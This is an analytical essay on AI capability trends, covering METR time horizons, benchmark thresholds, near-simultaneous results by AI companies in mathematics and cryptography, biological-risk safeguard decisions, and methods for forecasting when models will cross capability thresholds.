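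The holiday probably explains why so many reports came in January, several weeks after the models came out. It explains the overall change poorly, because a fad should have faded once people were back at work, and GitHub activity was high for the entire first quarter. By September 2026, Malo and colleagues counted about 20 times as many public code changes credited to AI tools as a year earlier, with 87% of them credited to Claude Code. Newer models account for some of that later growth, but people clearly kept using the tools after the break.

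### Did any measure jump?

METR's chart shows no jump at the frontier in November. Before the correction, the horizons on METR's January task suite were 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August) and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 (released 109 days later). That is 0.58 doublings, or one doubling every 188 days, slower than the 131-day doubling time METR estimated for models since 2023. Including GPT-5.2, which METR first put at 394 minutes, shortens the doubling time since August to 143 days. METR also called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "on-trend improvement" in its report on that model.

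The larger step came in February, after Willison had announced the inflection point, when the longest corrected horizon reached 12.0 hours, up from 5.9 hours 56 days earlier. Even this step may be partly noise. The first-reported horizon for Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, was almost twice the prediction from akimakimov's trend through all the record-setting models, but only 1.4 standard deviations above it.

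Claude users did see a jump in November, because Anthropic had been behind. On METR's older tasks, the horizon rose from 122 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 to 289 for Opus 4.5 in about eight weeks. With METR's newer testing software, they scored 164 and 270 minutes, so the improvement was between 1.6-fold and 2.4-fold. This could be why so many of the reports are about Claude, even though the longest horizon across all companies was growing at an ordinary pace.

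The Epoch index also rose steadily. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August, and a rise of 14 points a year would have put the best score at about 157 by February 5, when GPT-5.3-Codex scored 156.2. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's score rose from 76.3% with GPT-5.1 to 80.0% with GPT-5.2 a month later. In February, Opus 4.6 scored only 80.8%, although its time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2.

Some coding measures did not reflect what users liked about Opus 4.5. It scored 60 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both scored 62. But at launch it had the best score, 44%, on the company's test of difficult command-line tasks, which are closer to a coding agent's usual work.

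The clearest jump was on GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified office work in 44 occupations. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's work was at least as good as a professional's on 38.8% of tasks, and that GPT-5.2 raised this to 70.9% four months later. GDPval covers far more than coding. Percentage scores also usually rise fastest around 50%, so a steady gain in ability could look sudden on this test.

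Steady progress can also change behavior suddenly. Suppose a programmer saves 60 minutes when an agent does a job correctly, but spends 48 minutes on instructions and checking either way. At a success rate of 75%, each attempt loses three minutes on average. At 85%, it gains three. A ten-point improvement would sensibly take the programmer from never delegating such jobs to always delegating them. Parakhin explains Shopify's figures in much the same way, saying that small improvements added up until the tools were too good to ignore. Another commenter in orange_puff's thread thought the progress had been predictable and had simply become "good enough for people to notice".

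This explanation fits the capability data better than a jump does. It also accounts for the disagreement about dates, because programmers with easier jobs, or jobs that are quicker to check, would switch earlier.

### The two releases of February 5

Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, but the two models had different strengths:

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
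|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, corrected | 12.0 hours | 5.8 hours |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 64.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 65.4% | 77.3% |
| Epoch index | 155.0 | 156.2 |

*The OSWorld and Terminal-Bench scores are from akimakimov's journal.*

Opus 4.6's horizon was 2.06 times as long, which is just over one doubling, or 3.7 months of progress at the latest rate. But on the Epoch index, it was about a month behind. If the models had come out in different months, people could have used either measure to argue that the later one was overdue or early.

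The intervals for the two horizons overlap heavily, but mostly because of uncertainty about the tasks, which affects both models. A METR researcher replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* wrote that differences between models are generally significant, so Opus 4.6 was probably ahead on METR's tasks.

The size of Opus 4.6's lead depends on a few tasks. Without the public tasks, its horizon falls to 7.2 hours. If removing them changed GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon by no more than 10%, as was usual in METR's check, the lead shrinks from 3.7 months to between 18 and 50 days. The Project Euler results also suggest that the lead is specific to METR's tasks. On Project Euler problems, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.4 hours (90% interval 1.8–9.3), compared with 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released a month later. On METR's tasks, GPT-5.4's horizon is less than half of Opus 4.6's.

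Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on February 5, but on these point estimates, neither measure has a threshold that both companies first reached that day. A release crosses only the levels between a company's previous best score and its new one. Anthropic's longest time horizon rose from 4.9 hours to 12, while OpenAI's did not rise, because GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly below GPT-5.2. On the Epoch index, Anthropic went from just under 150 to just under 155. OpenAI had already passed 155 on December 11, evidently with a stronger version of GPT-5.2 than the one in the first table.

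If the horizons were off by a few percent, or the index by a fraction of a point, such a threshold would exist, so the data do not prove that the companies crossed at different times. But the only evidence that the two releases crossed the same threshold is their release dates.

### A common crossing, or one that people saw afterwards

If three companies really crossed a threshold of usefulness together, they should also improve at similar rates and reach neighboring thresholds within a short time of each other. The rates differed in this half-year, as Anthropic started well behind OpenAI and was catching up. Between August and February, Anthropic's longest time horizon grew about sevenfold, from 100 minutes with Opus 4.1 to 12 hours, while OpenAI's less than doubled. Using the 7.2-hour figure for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's still grew more than fourfold. Anthropic also gained 10.6 points on the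 Epoch index, while OpenAI gained 6.2.

The lags also depend heavily on the threshold:

| 50% time horizon | First to cross | Second to cross | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | OpenAI, August 7 (GPT-5) | Anthropic, November 24 (Opus 4.5) | 109 days |
| 4 hours | Anthropic, November 24 (Opus 4.5) | OpenAI, December 11 (GPT-5.2) | 17 days |
| 5.5 hours | OpenAI, December 11 (GPT-5.2) | Anthropic, February 5 (Opus 4.6) | 56 days |
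| 8 hours | Anthropic, February 5 (Opus 4.6) | OpenAI, after March 5 | over 28 days |

*Corrected horizons, except for GPT-5.*

The lead changes at every step, and the 17-day lag applies only to thresholds between 3.7 and 4.9 hours. There is another close pair at six hours, which Google passed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, two weeks after Anthropic. No OpenAI model that METR had measured by then had a corrected horizon that long, and neither did GPT-5.4 in March.

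On the Epoch index, Google passed 150 on November 18, and six days later Anthropic came within a few hundredths of a point of that score. The two results were close, but OpenAI had reached the same level in August, so in general capability Google and Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in November.

Nobody named the usefulness threshold in advance, so people could fit it to whichever releases they had in mind, and they disagreed about which releases those were. *AI 2027* did name a level in advance, 85% on SWE-bench, but no company appears to have reached it by mid-February 2026, when the highest score on akimakimov's list was 82.1%.

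Programmers' work did change, probably because agents improved steadily, Anthropic caught up quickly and cut its prices, and many programmers found during the same few weeks that delegating had become worth the trouble. The idea that Anthropic and OpenAI crossed a threshold together came mostly from looking back at a period with many releases. The best argument for it is that users needed agents with a horizon of about four hours, which the two companies reached 17 days apart. That is possible, but there is no independent reason to choose four hours.

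## Close arrivals in mathematics, cryptography and biological-risk levels

A threshold can also be an event, such as the proof of a conjecture or a company's decision to tighten its safeguards. With an event, nobody has to choose a number like four hours, so it is harder to move the threshold afterwards to make two companies look close. But there are still many events to choose from, and an event's date can depend on an exam timetable, a rumor or a company's caution.

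### Gold-medal scores in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which high-school students work on six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points. On July 19 of that year, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had scored 35, according to its *First Proof submissions*. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for a version of its Gemini Deep Think model.

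The students took the exam on July 15 and 16, so no company could have passed it earlier. The two days between the announcements mostly reflect differences in grading. OpenAI asked three former medalists to grade its answers, while Google DeepMind waited for the contest's coordinators to grade its own.

The exam takes place once a year, so the companies could have reached gold-medal ability many months apart. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28, one point short of gold, under looser conditions. People translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on a single problem. If Google DeepMind had reached gold level that fall and OpenAI only the following June, the July 2025 results would have looked the same.

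The equal scores may also hide a large gap between the two companies. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which hardly any students solved either. Any model that could solve the fifth problem but not the sixth would have scored about 35.

The exam does allow a fair comparison on a single date, with problems nobody had seen before. When the testing group MathArena gave the same problems to publicly available models, the best earned about 31% of the points. Both companies therefore had unreleased models far ahead of the public ones in mid-July 2025. This is decent evidence that the two companies were at a similar level in contest math, but it doesn't indicate which reached that level first.

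### Two proofs on November 23, 2026

Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released its own later that day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had posed the problem in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from an n × n table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both use all the products that take one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.

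This small difference matters a great deal. One can calculate the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that this is impossible for the permanent, and both companies proved it. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations. Ignoring constants, it is

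2^((log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI's bound has 5/4 where Anthropic's has 4/3. A fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), so Anthropic's bound exceeds it once log n is greater than k³, and OpenAI's does once log n is greater than k⁴. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n, which is all the conjecture requires, but Anthropic's result is stronger. Recording only that both companies proved the conjecture on November 23 omits this difference.

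张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, puts the gap between the releases at about four hours, while WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026) puts it at more than five. WATTBA also reports that OpenAI's change log dates its result to November 6, 17 days before OpenAI published it. If the log is right, Anthropic's release cannot have prompted OpenAI's proof.

Anthropic's release very probably did prompt OpenAI to publish that day, though. If OpenAI had picked a moment at random in the 30 days after November 6, the chance of it falling in the six hours after Anthropic's release would have been 6 in 720, or 0.8%. Both companies may have wanted to publish before Thanksgiving, which fell that Thursday, and this would raise the chance somewhat. The simpler explanation is still that OpenAI had a finished proof and published it because Anthropic had just published.

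The proofs weren't fully independent either. According to WATTBA, OpenAI's manuscript cites an October result by Anthropic's model Claude for one of its methods. On a first reading, Aaronson thought the two papers' techniques looked similar. Both use a kind of compression and end with a diagonalization, an argument that constructs something different from every item on a list. 张 reports that some key steps differ. The October result may have made the problem solvable for both companies, much as Vaughan Jones's work allowed four groups to find the HOMFLY polynomial.

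We can't tell from these dates which company found its proof first. OpenAI says it had one by November 6, and Anthropic had one by November 23. Anthropic's model might have found its proof weeks before OpenAI's or days before publication.

Four weeks earlier, the companies had released another pair of results in the opposite order. OpenAI announced that the exponential time hypothesis is false, and Anthropic later released its own paper, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) dates both announcements to Monday, October 26.

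Going by the public dates for this pair, Anthropic could have found its proof after hearing about OpenAI's. Copying a rival's new kind of model takes months, but a company that already has a strong model may need only hours to find a proof. Aaronson (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had used about three hours of heavy computing for each open problem it solved in a large release on October 6. People can react quickly too. By October 28, two researchers had posted simpler follow-up proofs that the hypothesis is false. A rival that hears of such a result also knows which answer to look for, which helps a lot when many people had expected the opposite.

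The large number of results also makes a matching pair easier to find. In that October release, OpenAI published 372 results after trying its model on about 4,000 problems. If a second company tried the same problems and solved just as many, the two would have about 35 solutions in common even if their successes were unrelated (4,000 × 0.093²). They would share many more if both found the same problems easy. We should therefore expect two companies with models this strong to share some solutions within a few months, and competition can explain why they publish on the same day.

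Even a rumor can change a publication date. Quanta Magazine describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone because of a rumor that AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem in the field.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A rumor also led OpenAI to start work on its best-known proof. On September 8, 2026, the company published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working privately on closely related problems for about a year. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives both sides' dates:

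| 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Obtain key results on the Euler and Boussinesq equations | |
| August 22 | Have a computer check their first AI-generated proof | |
| September 1 | | Starts work after hearing that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems |
| September 3 | Buckmaster contacts an OpenAI mathematician | Asks for details and offers computing resources |
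| September 5 | | Reaches its Navier–Stokes result |
| September 6 | Buckmaster talks to OpenAI researchers | Talks to Buckmaster |
| September 8 | | Publishes |

*Dates as each side gives them.*

The August 15 and September 5 results were different, although the 21 days between them look like a close arrival. The Euler equations leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, and the Boussinesq equations describe flow driven by differences in density. It would also be wrong to treat August 15 as Anthropic's crossing date, because neither employer officially backed the collaboration and the pair used OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude and other models.

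Even by OpenAI's own account, its work was not independent of Alpöge and Buckmaster's. Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that it later realized the rumor was related to the pair. The dispute is about whether OpenAI got anything more than the rumor. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI turned to forcing, the use of an outside force, only after it became aware of the pair's work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work.

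Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained on drafts he had entered into Codex. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI denies accessing any specific user's data but does not rule out that de-identified usage data improved its models. OpenAI also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. That period includes the August results, but not most of the year the pair had spent on the problem.

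Both sides drew on the same published research, so similar methods would not prove copying. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and that OpenAI's paper cites them. Buckmaster also credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Two groups that had read those papers could both have decided to try forcing. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages during the project, so its records should show when they began using forcing and whether a person suggested it. An outside mathematician with access to the records could probably resolve much of the dispute.

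Whoever is right, the rumor affected the date of the proof. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and its representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*. A company is more likely to make such a large effort on a problem it believes someone has just solved. The date therefore depends on when OpenAI decided to try, as well as on when its models became good enough. OpenAI used a new internal model, so it probably had not had the capability for long. But without the rumor, it might have tried weeks later or chosen a different problem.

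The gap between the two results is therefore poor evidence of a shared trend, but the timing shows that by early September OpenAI had a system that could produce such a proof within four days.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before publishing their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, in which they named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

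The companies chose the date of a joint statement together, so that date is not evidence that they made the discoveries at about the same time. Estimates of when they made them have to be based on when they started looking and when other people began to hear about results.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on July 28, describes two attacks that Anthropic researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In October, Aaronson heard from sources that AI companies had begun discreetly testing whether their latest internal models could break important cryptographic systems.

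On November 27, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that specific information pointed to the labs soon releasing a major theoretical result that posed no imminent danger. Aaronson had also heard "endless rumors" of more dangerous results, but had no specific information about them. In *AI #197*, published on December 3, Mowshowitz (2026) links to a joint statement by three US government bodies on recent advances in cryptography. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had also issued a joint statement urging a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

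If both companies began testing their newest models around the start of October, each found weaknesses within about two months. The shared starting date could explain most of the closeness in timing between their findings. Cryptography is an obvious target for a model that is good at mathematics, and a company that suspects its rival is looking for weaknesses has a strong reason to look too.

The claim of separate discovery is plausible, but separate discoveries aren't necessarily independent. Two teams that exchange no information can still have started because of the same rumor or built on the same published attack. Outsiders also can't tell whether the companies found the same weakness. If both models broke the same algorithm in the same way, that would be good evidence of similar abilities, whereas different flaws in different algorithms would show only that both models could find something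 in a large field that AI had barely searched.

The companies have a good reason to keep the details secret for now. But they told the government before the public, so officials presumably know when each company reported its finding. If the government later published those dates, they would give a latest possible date for each discovery and might help rule out that one company had heard about the other's finding before making its own.

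### Safeguards against biological weapons

In just over ten weeks in 2025, three developers each announced that a new model might give dangerous help to people trying to make biological weapons.

| Developer | Date and model | Threshold in its safety policy | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 22, Claude Opus 4 | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | It could not clearly rule out that the model had passed |
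| OpenAI | July 17, ChatGPT agent | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | It had no definitive evidence that the model had passed, but treated it as if it had |
| Google DeepMind | August 1, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Significant help for an actor with few resources, leading to a substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | The model had reached an alert level set below the threshold |

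The thresholds overlap, but a model could pass one without passing the others. OpenAI's covers creating a known threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it and Google DeepMind's refers to mass casualties. Because OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, its threshold still counts help that anyone could already get from an ordinary chatbot in 2024. A company that compared its model with the tools available at the time would exclude that help.

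None of the three developers announced that it had measured a model crossing a threshold. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI described its decision as a precaution. Google DeepMind sets its alert levels below its thresholds to give itself time to respond.

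Anthropic's measurements included a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Their plans scored about 25% on average when they had only the internet and 63% when they also had Opus 4. That is a large improvement, but the trial scored written plans and didn't test whether people could carry them out, so Anthropic had to judge how much the extra help would matter in practice. It decided that the result was too close to its level of concern to rule out the risk.

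When a company acts as soon as it can't rule out a danger, the date depends on how accurate its tests are. Suppose the dangerous level is 100 points on some scale, and two companies have equally capable models that improve by one point a month. The first company's tests are accurate to within two points and the second's to within six. The first will act at 98 points and the second at 94, so the second will act four months earlier. A company could also postpone the date by improving its tests.

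The order of the 2025 announcements is hard to explain by capability alone. Opus 4 scored between three and four points below OpenAI's earlier o3 on the Epoch index. OpenAI did not treat o3 as having reached its biological threshold, yet Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4. The index doesn't measure skill in biology, and Opus 4 may have been better at biology than its score suggests. But differences in the companies' caution and in their tests are at least as likely an explanation.

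The decisions may also have affected one another, since a company can more easily call its own model potentially dangerous once a rival has done so. OpenAI had warned in June that it expected its upcoming models to reach the threshold, so it had some time to prepare. Each developer announced its decision on the day it released the model, so the gaps between the dates partly reflect release schedules.

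The three announcements are good evidence that by August 2025 all three developers considered the danger real enough to act on. For a regulator deciding when to require safeguards, that date may be more useful than the dates when each developer's models became able to give this kind of help. To find those dates, the developers would have to run the same trial on a series of models and agree beforehand on what result counts as passing.

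## Forecasting a crossing date by extending a trend

Anyone who has results from the same test for a series of models can use them to forecast when a later model will pass a level that none has reached yet. With METR's time horizons, the usual method has three steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons against their release dates.
2. Find the date at which the line reaches the logarithm of the threshold.
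3. Resample the models and tasks many times, repeat the first two steps each time, and report the range that contains most of the resulting dates.

If the line stands at h₀ hours today and the horizon doubles every d months, the wait for a horizon of H hours is

wait = d × log₂(H/h₀)

Resampling the tasks and the models shows how much the date depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite and which models companies released. The resulting range of dates is still too narrow, because it leaves out the chance that the trend itself will change. METR's resampling also treats the time humans take on each task as exact. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in those times widens the intervals for horizons by 14%.

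### Forecasts from a 12-hour horizon

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. From there, the horizon would have to double 1.74 times to reach a 40-hour working week and 3.8 times to reach a 167-hour working month.

| Doubling time | 40 hours | 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's November 2026 update) | mid-August 2026 | March 2027 |
| 4.3 months (models since 2023) | late September 2026 | June 2027 |
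| 7 months (METR's original trend) | February 2027 | April 2028 |

The forecasts for 40 hours span six months and those for 167 hours span 13 months, because an error in the doubling time accumulates with each doubling.

METR's later measurements favor the two faster rates. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20 reportedly puts recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. On that evidence, a model had first crossed 40 hours by November 20, and the forecast of February 2027 was too late. An earlier model may have passed 40 hours before Astra did, so the update doesn't settle whether the August or September forecast was closer. The update also isn't a fair test of the 3.6-month rate, which was derived from it and so wasn't available in February.

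The starting point is as uncertain as the rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon in METR's data file as 5.3 to 60.6 hours. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, a 4.3-month doubling time puts the 40-hour crossing in February 2027, but if it was 60.6 hours, Opus 4.6 had already crossed.

A stricter success rate moves the date much further. At 80% success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, so 40 hours was 5.1 doublings away. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 4.3 months, it will reach 40 hours in December 2027.

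### Which models to fit

So far the example has started from a single model. Fitting a line to several models makes the forecast depend less on any one measurement, but with so few models, each still matters a lot. The fits below use seven leading models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (222), Claude Opus 4.5 (294), GPT-5.2 (354) and Claude Opus 4.6 (720).

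| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Height of the line on February 5, 2026 | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 121 days | 8.5 hours | early November 2026 |
| Without Opus 4.6 | 140 days | 7.1 hours | January 2027 |
| Without GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 115 days | 9.6 hours | late September 2026 |

*Least-squares fits to METR's 50% horizons. The first three horizons predate METR's correction of March 2026.*

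The fit without Opus 4.6 is a small test of the method, because it uses only models released by December 2025 to predict one released in February. It predicted 7.1 hours and METR measured 12, so Opus 4.6 arrived about three and a half months ahead of the trend. That is a large error for a forecast made eight weeks ahead, although 7.1 hours is well inside METR's interval for the model. Adding Opus 4.6 to the fit moves the predicted date for reaching 40 hours 11 weeks earlier. Leaving out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which Opus 4.5 beat five days after its release, moves the date another five weeks. Even with all seven models, the ordinary 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 87 to 202 days.

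A longer history gives a steadier slope, but the slope may be out of date. In its January 2026 revision, METR reported doubling times for three starting dates:

| Models released since | Doubling time | 40 hours | 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | September 2026 | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | July 2026 | January 2027 |

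*Dates calculated from 12 hours on February 5, 2026.*

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though 196 days is closer to six and a half. The rounding alone accounts for the two-month difference between the 167-hour date here and the one in the earlier table. For models since 2023, the two ends of METR's interval give 40-hour crossing dates of August 2026 and November 2026.

The 131-day figure has held up well. Malo and colleagues, using METR's data as of October 2026, got 129 days for models since 2023. The 2019 trend has been less accurate. Cotra calculated in January that it implied a longest horizon of just under 20 hours at the end of 2026, but models had reportedly reached about twice that by November.

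Fitting trends to shorter periods can give confusing results. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A few months later, METR fitted a trend to all models since the start of 2024, on the same, older task suite, and got 109 days, which is shorter than either year's estimate. More models had come out by then, but a fit to so few points also depends heavily on how low the first one is.

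METR fits its line only to models that set a record when they came out, which is 11 of the 14 it has re-measured. That suits a forecast of when a model will first cross a threshold, since cheaper and weaker models would pull the line down. But a model is more likely to look like a record if METR overestimates its horizon. A forecast that starts from the latest record, such as the one from 12 hours, includes any such overestimate, which makes the forecast date too early. At the 121-day doubling time, starting from Opus 4.6 instead of the fitted line would move the 40-hour date from early November to early September.

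### Exponential growth and the alternatives

A straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If the first takes d months, then n doublings take

d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

With a first doubling of 4.3 months, even a modest change from one doubling to the next matters a great deal for distant thresholds:

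| Each doubling takes | 40 hours | 167 hours | 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | mid-September 2026 | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| the same time | late September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 10% more time than the last | late September 2026 | August 2027 | October 2029 |

For a 40-hour threshold, the shape of the curve changes the date by about a week either way, so the starting point and the current rate matter much more. For a threshold of one working year, the fastest and slowest curves give dates 21 months apart. In the fastest, the horizon doubles infinitely many times in 43 months and becomes infinite in September 2029. This is absurd if taken literally, but it could be read as the point at which agents can do tasks of any length that people can do.

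METR compared several curves for models released from early 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejected a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because the data showed no slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This makes a logistic curve a poor choice for forecasting today, but growth could still level off.

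The curve that best fits past data may not predict best, so Epoch AI tested eight curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the first few models, predicted the results of later ones, then added the next model to the fit and repeated this. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their typical error on models released in the next six months, a period it had chosen beforehand. It ran the test on four measures: its capability index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a math index and an index based on WeirdML.

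On the first three, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen over time also did well, so Epoch concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The results were similar whether Epoch used record-setting models, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or the best score available on each day.

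The test somewhat favors the winning curve, because Epoch already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend when it gave them their own line. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known to do this. Fitting two lines also doesn't help predict the next change in the trend.

The choice of scale raises a similar problem. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI capability has no scale with equal units. A straight line on one scale can be a curve on another, so two forecasters who extend straight lines, one in index points and the other in log hours, may be making different predictions without realizing it.

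### Why progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI also estimated that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The two changes are six months apart and differ in size by about a factor of two, which gives an idea of how imprecise such estimates are with so few models.

The most common explanation is reasoning models. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, which fits the October date but not the April one. In Epoch's data from around the end of 2025, the best score rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months to April 9, 2024, then by five points in the next six weeks, before any reasoning model existed. But those five points are within the margin of error, so they are weak evidence for an earlier cause.

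Epoch notes that within a few months, companies made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. They also let models use more computing power to answer each question, and models began to write out their reasoning. These changes help most when a program can check the answer, as in coding and math, and the three measures that sped up are concentrated in those fields. The faster slope may therefore not apply to a threshold in a field where answers are hard to check.

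Some of the speed-up on METR's chart may come from its scale, which measures tasks by how long they take humans. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. The longest horizons rose through most of that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so they could grow quickly without much gain in ability. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because the Epoch index doesn't use human times and sped up by more.

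If reinforcement learning caused the faster slope, progress may slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power. Suppose it starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows threefold. Its share would reach 11% after two years and 37% after three. Less than a year later, it would need all of the company's training compute, and from then on it could grow only as fast as the total. Early in 2026, some forecasters used this argument to predict that doubling times would return to seven months by the end of that year or during 2027.

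METR's doubling time showed no sign of such a slowdown by November 2026, when it was 3.6 months. The argument could still be right about 2027, since companies don't publish how they divide their compute. Even if it is, the slowdown would have a limited effect on forecasts for the nearer thresholds. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to seven on January 1, 2027, the forecast for 167 hours would move from late March to mid-June.

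### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second speed-up may have begun in late 2025. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

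The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. This second range is more useful for forecasting because it includes some of the uncertainty about whether METR chose the right models and dates.

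Part of the increase comes from models the public hasn't seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. The difference affects forecasts because a jump happens once, whereas a steeper slope brings every later crossing forward.

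*Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos may have used more compute than Anthropic's trend implies, in which case later models could fall back toward the old pace. METR had access to compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Putting more of the available compute into one large model could still have produced a one-time gain, but given METR's assessment, compute is a poor explanation for the whole change.

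METR guesses that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, better models could speed up work on their successors, and the slope might keep steepening. But METR is substantially uncertain about that share and thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025. It also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

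Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that it was withholding confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which a forecaster would need to judge whether the new pace can last.

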